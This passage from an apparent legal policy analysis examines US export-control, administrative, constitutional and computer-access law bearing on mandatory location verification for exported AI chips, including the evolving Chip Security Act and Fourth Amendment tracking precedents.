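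| Recordkeeping | Existing records only | Yes on paper, but difficult abroad | Yes |
| Shipment inspection | No | Only for goods leaving the United States | Yes, at departure |
| Subpoena or information demand | Existing information | Difficult if the reseller has no US presence | Yes |
| Approved data center program | Chips received under the program | No | No, because the program replaces individual licenses |

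### What a seller must know to be liable after resale

Suppose an American server maker lawfully sells 500 machines to a distributor in Singapore, a sale that needs no license, and the distributor reexports them to Shenzhen without the required license. BIS can impose a civil penalty on the distributor without proving that it meant to break the law, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted strict liability for civil export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The server maker did not make the reexport, so its liability depends largely on what it knew.

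The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something has happened or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. For example, if the distributor ordered 500 servers for an office with no power supply to run them, the server maker would take a legal risk by shipping them without asking questions.

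Without such a warning sign, though, exporters have no duty under BIS's "know your customer" guidance to verify what a customer tells them, unless the regulations expressly require it. This is probably the most important sentence in the EAR for location checks, because it lets a manufacturer lawfully sell a controlled chip to a plausible distributor and never check where it ends up. It also leaves BIS room to end that practice by writing an express requirement into the regulations.

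A location check can alert the seller to an export violation. The EAR forbid anyone to sell, transfer, finance or service a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If a signed reply proves that one of the servers is in Shenzhen, the manufacturer can't keep repairing or updating it without authorization from BIS. It would also have to consider carefully whether to send the distributor another 500.

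A missing reply is weaker evidence, because the owner may have switched the machine off or a firewall may be blocking the messages. One missing reply among 500 would hardly amount to knowledge of diversion, but if all 500 stopped in the week after delivery, the manufacturer would have a warning sign and would need to follow it up.

The current rules give a cautious company a reason not to check where its chips are, because whatever it finds may create new legal duties. They also penalize deliberate ignorance. A company that ran location checks for years and turned them off when a suspicious customer appeared would have trouble justifying that decision. It would be in a better position if it had never built the feature, even though the system depends on companies noticing smugglers.

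Violating ECRA carries heavy penalties. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged a value of at least $510 million, and twice that would exceed $1 billion.

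### How the Chip Security Act changed

Lawmakers introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, and sent it to the Foreign Affairs Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. License holders would have to report credible information about diversion or tampering.

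By late August, Huizenga had submitted a draft amendment that doubled the deadline, giving Commerce one year to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" (US House of Representatives, 2025). The amendment still required license holders to notify the department.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a much looser version in March 2026. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year, which could be a periodic audit, a certification, a ping or anything else that Commerce accepted. The mechanism would no longer have to verify the chip's location, as in the 2025 texts, but "whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

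This is close to the easier of the two tasks that IAPS distinguished, which is showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. A single ping from Singapore could show that without revealing that the owner had moved the chip to Jakarta in breach of its license, or that a Chinese company was renting it over the internet.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects to the longer deadlines and suspects they resulted from industry pressure, mainly from SIA. The timing only partly supports that suspicion. SIA and other groups had been asking the House committee for a slower process since July 2025, but SIA's public opposition came in March 2026, seven months after the August draft had extended the deadline to a year.

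Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a data center that knows when the auditors will come can move incriminating equipment first. The Super Micro indictment alleges something very similar. But the bill doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga offered a fuller text, dated June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the House defense bill. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would start studying possible mechanisms as soon as the bill became law. It would report its choices to Congress within 210 days of enactment, publish proposed regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. The requirement would apply "to the extent consistent with" the department's own recommendations, so the Secretary could limit it by recommending little.

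The rule would cover controlled chips designed or marketed for data centers, but not ordinary central processors or chips that mainly route network traffic. It would apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether or not they needed a license. Covering transactions that need no license is the amendment's largest addition to BIS's current powers, because Commerce could then require a check on a server sold to Malaysia without reimposing worldwide licensing.

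Chips already abroad are a harder case. The main duty applies to a product that "is exported", reexported or transferred, which most naturally means a future movement. A chip installed in Johor in 2025 would come under the rule if its owner sold it to another company there, but probably not if it stayed where it was. A separate provision would let the Secretary verify the location and ownership of a product that "has been exported". That wording does seem to include chips already abroad, but the provision doesn't clearly require their owners to respond.

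Commerce could demand information for its own register of chips, locations and users from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip, including resellers. But the demand would cover products "being exported", so an old shipment might again fall outside it.

The May 2025 text required a license holder to report when it had credible evidence that something was wrong. The reporting duty would now become optional for Commerce and, if the department adopted it, broader for companies. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, once the company has had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. A company might well have to report a chip because a congested connection prevented that confirmation, which the May 2025 text would not have required.

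"Destinations of concern" are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia, and any others that the Secretary adds. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would also have to propose ways of applying the rule in countries with privacy or data localization laws, "providing flexibility" where those laws called for it. This partly addresses TechNet's warning about foreign law by letting Commerce relax its own rule, but it cannot make a location check legal where another country's law forbids it.

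Commerce would make a further assessment of stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. It could impose an enhancement up to two years after completing an assessment, so the last could arrive as late as seven years after the bill became law. The department could also waive any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its ordinary export control powers had not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing a waiver. A Secretary who disliked the mandate would find it easier to recommend a weak mechanism at the start than to meet these conditions.

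Under the amendment, violating the new section would count as violating ECRA and carry the same civil and criminal penalties, a point the original bill left open. Careless companies could be fined and willful smugglers imprisoned. The amendment would also extend ECRA's confidentiality provision to the information Commerce collects.

### The defense bill of December 2026

The Chip Security Act's path to a final vote was through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy. An earlier chip measure had been left out of the previous year's NDAA for political reasons. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, and negotiators released a combined text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services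 Committee (2026).

The House's final version of the defense authorization bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The combined text is a new House bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so it needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

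*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the chip-tracking provision in the bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, only as "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling". Negotiators often rewrite a measure before adding it to a defense bill, and they softened the one on chipmaking equipment. The June amendment therefore shows what Congress was considering, but its deadlines, reporting trigger, penalties and confidentiality terms may differ from those in the December bill, and companies planning for compliance should not treat them as final.

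The same defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld also report. The license requirement would cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, which a location check alone would not detect.

### What a company could challenge in court

Companies usually challenge federal regulations in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, and it lets a court strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts BIS's work under ECRA from nearly all of these provisions. BIS can issue a location-check rule without inviting comments, and a chip designer can't use the APA to challenge the rule on the grounds that the agency ignored the cost or misjudged the technology.

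A company can still claim that BIS acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS was violating a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The Supreme Court took an equally narrow view of such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a nuclear waste site.

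Under that standard, a challenge to a ping condition in a license would almost certainly fail, because ECRA expressly allows conditions and does not ban location checks. A rule ordering companies to locate every chip they had ever sold would be more vulnerable, but the challenger would still need to show that BIS had crossed a clear limit. Arguing that "measures for compliance" should be read more narrowly probably would not be enough.

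*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) helps companies less than it may seem to. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. But it based that decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, and ECRA exempts BIS from them. A judge hearing an *ultra vires* claim could interpret ECRA independently and still uphold the rule, because the company must show that the rule clearly violates the statute, not just that its own reading is better.

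*Loper Bright* could matter more if BIS tried to punish someone. ECRA requires notice and a formal hearing before a civil penalty, and a prosecutor must prove a criminal case in court. A defendant could argue that the location rule is invalid because Congress never authorized it. The judge would then have a stronger reason to decide the question without deferring to BIS. But few large companies would deliberately break the rule to make that argument, because they depend on BIS for other licenses.

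In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Drafts of the Chip Security Act call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A company could argue that a technique isn't feasible, or that Commerce may not require one invented after that date. Either argument would be hard to make against pings, given the working prototypes on H100 chips and Nvidia's own software.

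If Congress enacted the June wording, the APA exemption would apply to the new rule too. But the amendment also orders Commerce to publish a proposal and consult the public, and a company could sue if the department skipped those steps. Its *ultra vires* claim would be stronger than one based on a general complaint about fairness, because it would rely on a specific command in the new statute. The amendment's wording on kill switches would help a challenger less because it still forbids nothing, and the same is true of its similar wording on hardware changes.

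The Paperwork Reduction Act also constrains how BIS can collect location records. Before an agency collects the same information from ten or more people, it generally needs approval from the White House budget office and must display a control number. Without that number, the agency cannot penalize people for failing to supply the information. ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Act. BIS would probably need approval for a standing order to submit location records, but generally not for a demand made while investigating a particular company.

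An exporter can appeal a condition on its own license within Commerce, to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, but it cannot use that procedure to challenge a regulation. Constitutional claims also remain available, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has clearly said so.

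## Constitutional limits on compelled tracking and reporting

The US Constitution probably does not prevent the government from requiring location checks on exported chips. Many of the chips belong to foreign companies abroad, which have no constitutional rights there. US companies have rights, but their claims would be fairly weak if the checks recorded only location and followed a fixed routine. No court has yet ruled on a chip's location, so the closest precedents involve chemical drums, phones, fishing boats and bank records.

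Most of those rulings apply the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, or when they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For a search to be reasonable in a criminal investigation, officials must generally get a warrant from a judge first.

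### Trackers hidden in drums and cans

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help them follow a car, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. Minnesota police suspected several men of making illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they put the beeper in a drum of chloroform before one of the men bought it, then followed the drum by car and by radio signal to a cabin in Wisconsin.

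A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, federal agents hid a beeper in a can of ether, again with the seller's consent. The Court held that selling the can with the beeper inside was neither a search nor a seizure, but that the agents did conduct a search when they used the beeper to confirm that the can was inside a private house. The can had also been stored in a commercial storage building. The Court found no search there because the beeper led agents to the building without showing which locker held the can, but it would have found one if the beeper had identified the locker.

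A chip sold with a location mechanism inside resembles the can of ether, because the buyer receives both with the tracker already installed. A ping that places the chip within 100 km reveals much less than the beeper, which placed the can in a storage building. The comparison helps the government less if officials can match the ping with a registry that lists the chip's address, and it favors the owner if that address is a home.

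It also matters whether the tracking mechanism is installed before or after the customer takes possession. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. The Court held that attaching the device to gather information was a search. It distinguished *Karo*, where the buyer had accepted a can with the beeper already inside, because Jones already had the car when police attached the device. If the government ordered Nvidia to push a tracking update to servers that customers already owned, they could argue that their case was closer to *Jones*. The government would reply that *Jones* concerned physical intrusion and that the Court left purely electronic signals to the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. No court has settled whether a compelled firmware update counts as an intrusion. An owner who knowingly installed the update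 would have a weaker case.

### Why a server is not a phone

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police obtained records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The Court called its decision "narrow" and did not address other business records that happen to reveal location, or collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Export checks could fall within either category.

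The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users within 150 meters of the bank, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data with Google. The justices rejected both arguments, 6–3. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

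*Chatrie* weakens the Action Fund's argument that a 50-mile circle reveals too little to worry about. The Supreme Court said that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of how much information the government gets or how sensitive it is. A data center operator still has to show that it could reasonably expect its chips' location to stay private, and servers differ from phones on this point.

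Google's system recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within about 20 meters. People carry their phones to the doctor, to political meetings and home at night. A server stays in its rack, so its location shows where a company keeps its equipment. That may be commercially sensitive, but it reveals little about anyone's private life.

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter an ordinary workplace if the owner objected. But businesses can expect less privacy than people at home. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court held that environmental officials did not conduct a search when they photographed a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air. Like an aerial photograph, a ping reveals something about a site without anyone entering it, but it requires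 a reply from the owner's machine.

A data center that already uses Nvidia's location service would have a further difficulty because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976). The majority in *Chatrie* refused to apply the doctrine because people don't really choose to share a diary of their movements by using a smartphone. A company that signs up for a monitoring service has made a more deliberate choice. Still, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), there is "serious doubt" about whether the doctrine survives for digital information, so BIS should not rely on the doctrine too heavily.

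Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have treated the location data as Chatrie's personal property. Chatrie's agreement with Google let him review, edit, export and delete the data, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. On this view, a data center's claim would depend on its contract with the chip designer. A data center that could delete its location log would have a better claim than one whose chip designer owned the log and only let customers view it.

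Having companies run the location checks, as supporters of the Chip Security Act expect, would not exempt the checks from the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, including some that the rules authorized but did not require. A location service that Nvidia sells on its own initiative is private conduct, but a court would probably treat the same pings as government action if the Commerce Department required them.

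A court would probably find that pinging a server in a commercial building is not a search, provided the mechanism was in the chip when the owner bought it. The government would be unwise to depend on that conclusion, but it can also argue that the checks are reasonable even if they are searches.

### Required records

The strongest precedent for reporting duties is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Supreme Court upheld federal requirements that banks keep copies of checks and other records and report cash transactions above $10,000. The banks were parties to the transactions they had to report, and investigators still needed a subpoena or other ordinary legal process to see the records the banks kept.

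On this reasoning, Commerce can require an exporter to record and report who bought a chip and where it went. The exporter is less like a bank when it must report on a chip that a distributor resold two years earlier, because the exporter took no part in the resale. That probably wouldn't make the duty unconstitutional, since the exporter would be reporting the result of its own check. But two of the justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the bank reporting rules could raise substantial constitutional questions. A live government feed of every chip's location would be more likely to raise those questions than a company log that officials could subpoena.

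A company also cannot refuse to report a diversion on the grounds that the report would incriminate it, because corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. An individual who trades in chips under their own name has that privilege, and might be able to invoke it if the rule required a confession to smuggling rather than a routine record of sales.

### Fishing boats and junkyards

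A regulator may search a business without a warrant if the purpose is not ordinary crime control. But the business must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, because the rule gave hotels no chance to seek that review. The Court did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the registers.

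The government does not have to offer this opportunity in a "closely regulated" industry, where owners expect inspections. The main case is *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the inspection under a three-part test: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules must limit inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

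The closest ruling on electronic tracking is *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a GPS device that records their position once a minute whenever they are in the water, even on personal trips. The court upheld the rule under *Burger*. It required Maine to show that it needed to search without warrants, but not that it needed such frequent readings. The court also saw an advantage in automatic tracking, which treats every boat alike and so leaves inspectors no discretion to abuse.

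That reasoning would easily cover a weekly ping that reported only a chip's identity, time and region. It would fit less well if BIS officials could ping any company's chips whenever they chose. A fixed schedule is therefore safer than a purely discretionary power, though BIS could add checks for stated reasons, such as a missed reply.

But in *Thompson*, Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry. The First Circuit refused to let the lobstermen withdraw their concession on appeal, so it did not decide whether *Patel* had made it harder for an industry to qualify as closely regulated.

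In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down a similar rule in *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce*. Commerce had required charter fishing boats to transmit their GPS location continuously, at the owners' expense and even during personal trips. The court found several violations of the Administrative Procedure Act and said the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment". A commentary in Notice & Comment called the trial judge's earlier opinion upholding the rule "quite sound". A Texas server maker such as Dell could cite the Fifth Circuit's ruling against a chip-tracking rule, although ECRA would bar most of the procedural arguments that helped the boat owners.

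The Supreme Court declined to hear the lobstermen's appeal on October 5, 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). The refusal leaves the disagreement between the appeals courts unresolved and does not endorse the lower court's decision. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) had asked the justices to treat a mandatory tracker as a trespass, relying on *Jones*. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that the First Circuit's approach would let any agency impose continuous GPS tracking "with no judicial oversight and no endpoint". This is a fair criticism of how little the court demanded of Maine, but an agency would still have to show that the industry was closely regulated.

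It is uncertain whether chip exporting qualifies as a closely regulated industry. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Exporters of controlled chips can point out that most of their business is ordinary manufacturing and that few rules applied to AI chips before 2022. The government would reply that Congress has controlled militarily useful exports almost continuously since 1940, and that anyone selling these chips abroad knows it. A court might accept that argument for exporters, but would be less likely to accept it for every data center that owns an advanced chip, including those that export nothing.

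BIS can largely avoid this question by letting companies challenge a demand before it penalizes them. That would satisfy *Patel* even if chip exporting is an ordinary industry, and it would add little burden. A smuggler could use the delay to move machines, but BIS could seek a warrant without telling the target, as the Court suggested police could do if they feared a hotel would falsify its register.

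The purpose of the checks also matters. In *Burger*, the Court allowed the state to use evidence from a regulatory inspection in a criminal case, so BIS could pass evidence of smuggling to prosecutors. But if the FBI began using the pings to locate servers in ordinary fraud investigations, the government would find it harder to describe the system as export regulation, and getting a warrant would be safer.

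### Owners outside the United States

The owner of a server in Johor will usually have no Fourth Amendment claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US agents working with Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The man was in US custody awaiting trial, but the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect property abroad belonging to a foreigner with no substantial voluntary connection to the United States. A foreign company with a large American business could argue that it has such a connection, but a Malaysian firm that had only bought American servers would have little basis for that argument.

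The result should be the same if BIS gets the location record from Nvidia's computers in California. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the government needed no warrant for emails it had collected inside the United States while targeting a foreigner abroad, because the warrant requirement depended on the target's location rather than the place of collection. Nvidia could still object on its own behalf to an overly broad demand, but it generally could not assert its customer's privacy rights.

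In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court confirmed the general rule that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress had required groups that received US money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American groups had already won an exemption on free speech grounds, but the Court refused to extend it to their foreign affiliates. It held that a separately incorporated affiliate could not claim the American group's rights.

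A cloud company's Fourth Amendment protection can therefore depend on its corporate structure. Suppose an American company rents out computing power from a data center in Singapore. It can invoke the Fourth Amendment if it owns the servers, but if its Singaporean subsidiary owns them, the subsidiary probably can't, even if the same executives run both companies.

The American owner's claim would also be weaker abroad than at home. In a 2008 case about the bombings of US embassies in East Africa, the federal appeals court in New York held that US officials did not need a warrant to search an American citizen's home in Kenya, but that the search still had to be reasonable. A routine ping of a commercial server would probably pass that test, but remotely copying the customer's files would be much harder to justify.

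At a smuggling trial, a foreign defendant with no substantial US connection couldn't exclude evidence that a ping had located a server in Shenzhen. An American defendant would first have to show a personal stake in the server or its data, which might undermine a claim to have had nothing to do with the server.

Chips inside the United States would raise the most serious constitutional issue. If they carried the same location-verification mechanism as exported chips, BIS might be technically able to ping a chip in Ohio. The owner there would have full constitutional rights, and the government could not justify the check as export monitoring.

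### Whether a location mechanism takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A manufacturer might argue that a mandatory location-verification mechanism takes part of its chip. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small. The case concerned a New York law that required landlords to let a cable company attach wires and small boxes to their buildings.

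The argument is weak because *Loretto* concerned equipment that the landlord did not own. The Court said that a law requiring landlords to install and own the equipment might be different. A chip designer would build its own location feature, much as a carmaker installs seat belts, and the buyer would own the finished product. A rule requiring data centers to house a government-owned tracking box would be closer to *Loretto*.

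*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) shows that the government can't always avoid a takings claim by calling a requirement a condition of sale. Raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, which in one year claimed 47%. The Court found a taking and rejected the argument that the growers could avoid the requirement by selling something else. But a location rule doesn't take any chips, and the Court has held since *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

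Chip owners would have a better takings claim against inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that reasonable searches are not takings, and that inspections required as a condition of a license generally aren't either. A location check that is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment is therefore unlikely to be a taking.

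A kill switch would change the takings analysis because it could deprive owners of the use of their chips, perhaps by mistake. A leak or deliberate publication of location records might also change it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A successful takings claim would usually lead to payment rather than an end to the program, and the loss from answering a weekly ping would be tiny.

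### Compelled code and compelled reports

The First Amendment generally stops the government from forcing people to speak, and several courts have treated computer code as speech. Two of the main cases arose from export controls on encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained a mathematician from publishing source code. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code does.

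The government would rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. Firmware that answers a ping is almost entirely functional. A court would probably ask whether the requirement served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and a narrow location check should pass that test.

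An order that dictated how engineers write the code would be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than one that let companies choose any method that worked. In its unresolved 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple argued that making it write software would compel speech. A chip designer could make the same argument, though nobody has yet won with it on similar facts.

A requirement to report diversion is even less likely to violate the First Amendment if the reports are factual and go only to the government. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that it could not be made to disclose its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which concerned minerals that might have financed war in central Africa, the same court held that companies could not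 be forced to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

A rule requiring Nvidia to announce on its website that a named customer was a suspected smuggler would give the company a serious First Amendment claim. A confidential notice that a particular chip did not respond to a location check is much closer to the investment manager's report.

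## US statutes on privacy, interception, computer access and business secrets

US computer and privacy statutes probably do not stop a company from pinging a chip if its owner has agreed. Pinging a chip after the owner has refused is riskier, mainly because of the federal law against hacking, under which even a Malaysian data center with no Fourth Amendment rights might be able to sue. Once BIS has a location record, other statutes keep it from the public but allow much of the US government to see it. Those statutes place few limits on a private company that runs the checks.

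### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A server is a computer under the Act, and a single AI chip probably is too, because the definition covers high-speed devices that process data. The Act also covers machines abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication, so it would cover a server in Johor that American customers rent.

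A ping obtains information from the server, so the dispute would be about whether the ping was authorized. Selling a product does not give the seller a permanent right to connect to it. But if the buyer accepted the location feature in a license agreement or knowingly switched it on, that would normally count as permission.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that he had not violated the CFAA. A person who may obtain information for one purpose does not break this law by obtaining it for another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court asked whether a person can access the computer, or the relevant part of it, at all. It applied that test both to access without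 authorization and to exceeding authorized access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021).

This helps chip designers. If a data center let Nvidia contact its chips to diagnose faults, and Nvidia also used the replies to look for smuggled chips, the data center might sue for breach of contract, but the second purpose would not make the contact hacking. But permission to query the firmware would not extend to customers' files, because the Court treated authorization as separate for each area of a computer.

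The Court left open whether a contract or policy can put a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier can. A firewall is a technical barrier, so a designer that disguised its pings to get through one would be taking a serious legal risk on either view. A letter from a data center telling Nvidia to stop accessing its computers may also be enough to make further access unauthorized. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company had no authorization to keep accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

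The closest disputes about products already sold concern printers. Customers sued HP for sending firmware over the internet that made their printers reject other companies' ink. In 2020 a federal judge in California dismissed one such CFAA claim. Mondaq's *Avoiding Claims Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the buyer had relied on HP's packaging and store page, which carried a warning.

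Another group of printer owners accused HP of secretly collecting data on which cartridges they used. HP told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) that its online privacy statement disclosed the practice. The owners answered that they had not seen HP's web pages and had not bought their printers on its website. The judge granted only part of HP's motion to dismiss, leaving the complaint "largely intact", according to Law Street Media's *Plaintiffs Largely Prevail in HP Printer Firmware Class Action Dismissal Opinion*. The ruling did not decide whether HP had broken the law.

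Chip designers could face the same argument about notice. If a server passes through a distributor and two resellers, the data center may never see the terms the distributor accepted.

An owner who wants to sue must also show harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *So v. HP, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), HP argued that the customer had not alleged a loss that large. A ping itself causes almost no loss, although the owner could count the reasonable cost of investigating unexplained contact. A faulty location update would give the owner a better case. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia refused to dismiss a CFAA suit over a remote update that had allegedly put a Porsche's communications unit into a "near-continuous reboot cycle" (Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021)). But the Act does not allow suits over negligently designed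 firmware, so an owner would need to prove more than a programming mistake.

### The exception for investigators

The CFAA does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by a US law enforcement or intelligence agency. BIS agents can execute warrants and make arrests, so the bureau's enforcement arm very likely counts as a law enforcement agency. The exception would probably protect agents who pinged a particular server while investigating a suspected diversion, as well as Nvidia if it sent the ping at their direction.

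The exception is a poor fit for routine checks that companies run themselves, because a court might see those as the companies' own compliance work. The agency's activity also needs a separate legal basis, which a statute requiring remote checks would provide. A statute that let exporters choose paper audits instead would be less helpful, since a company could comply without contacting the chip.

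The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes unauthorized access to computers, so it does not cover a buyer who ships its own server to Shenzhen, even though location checks could help prosecutors find that buyer. Prosecutors could use the Act against someone who broke into a landmark server to alter its clock, or who stole chips' signing keys from the designer's network.

### Logging a chip's network address

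A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers someone dialed, while a trap and trace device identified incoming callers. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), both terms now include a "process" that captures routing or addressing information. Nobody may use either without a court order unless an exception applies. A landmark server that logs the network address on a chip's reply fits the wording of the ban. But almost every website that logs its visitors fits it too, so there is good reason to doubt that a court would apply the ban so literally.

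A provider of an electronic communication service may record this data to operate, maintain or test the service, to protect it from abuse, or with the user's consent. An internet provider plainly qualifies, but a chip designer whose server only exchanges timed messages with its own chips might not qualify, because it doesn't give customers a way to communicate. The consent exception applies only to providers, so it might technically not cover the designer even if a data center consents.

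Prosecution is still unlikely, since the government would have to prove a knowing violation. Chip owners cannot sue under the chapter. The chapter also gives a complete defense to anyone who relied in good faith on a "statutory authorization", so a law expressly requiring companies to ping chips would remove most of the remaining risk. The defense extends to claims under "any other law", so a company might try to use it against a CFAA suit too.

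California has a similar pen register law, also with a consent exception, and people there can claim $5,000 per violation. They have used it to sue websites that record visitors' network addresses, and judges have disagreed about whether those claims are valid. A designer based in California probably faces a greater risk from a private suit under this law than from a federal prosecution.

The federal Wiretap Act is less of a problem. It restricts the interception of a message's contents, which the U.S. Code defines as its "substance, purport, or meaning". The landmark server's operator is a party to the exchange, so the Act generally lets it record the communication. A system that read customers' traffic to locate a chip would lose that protection.

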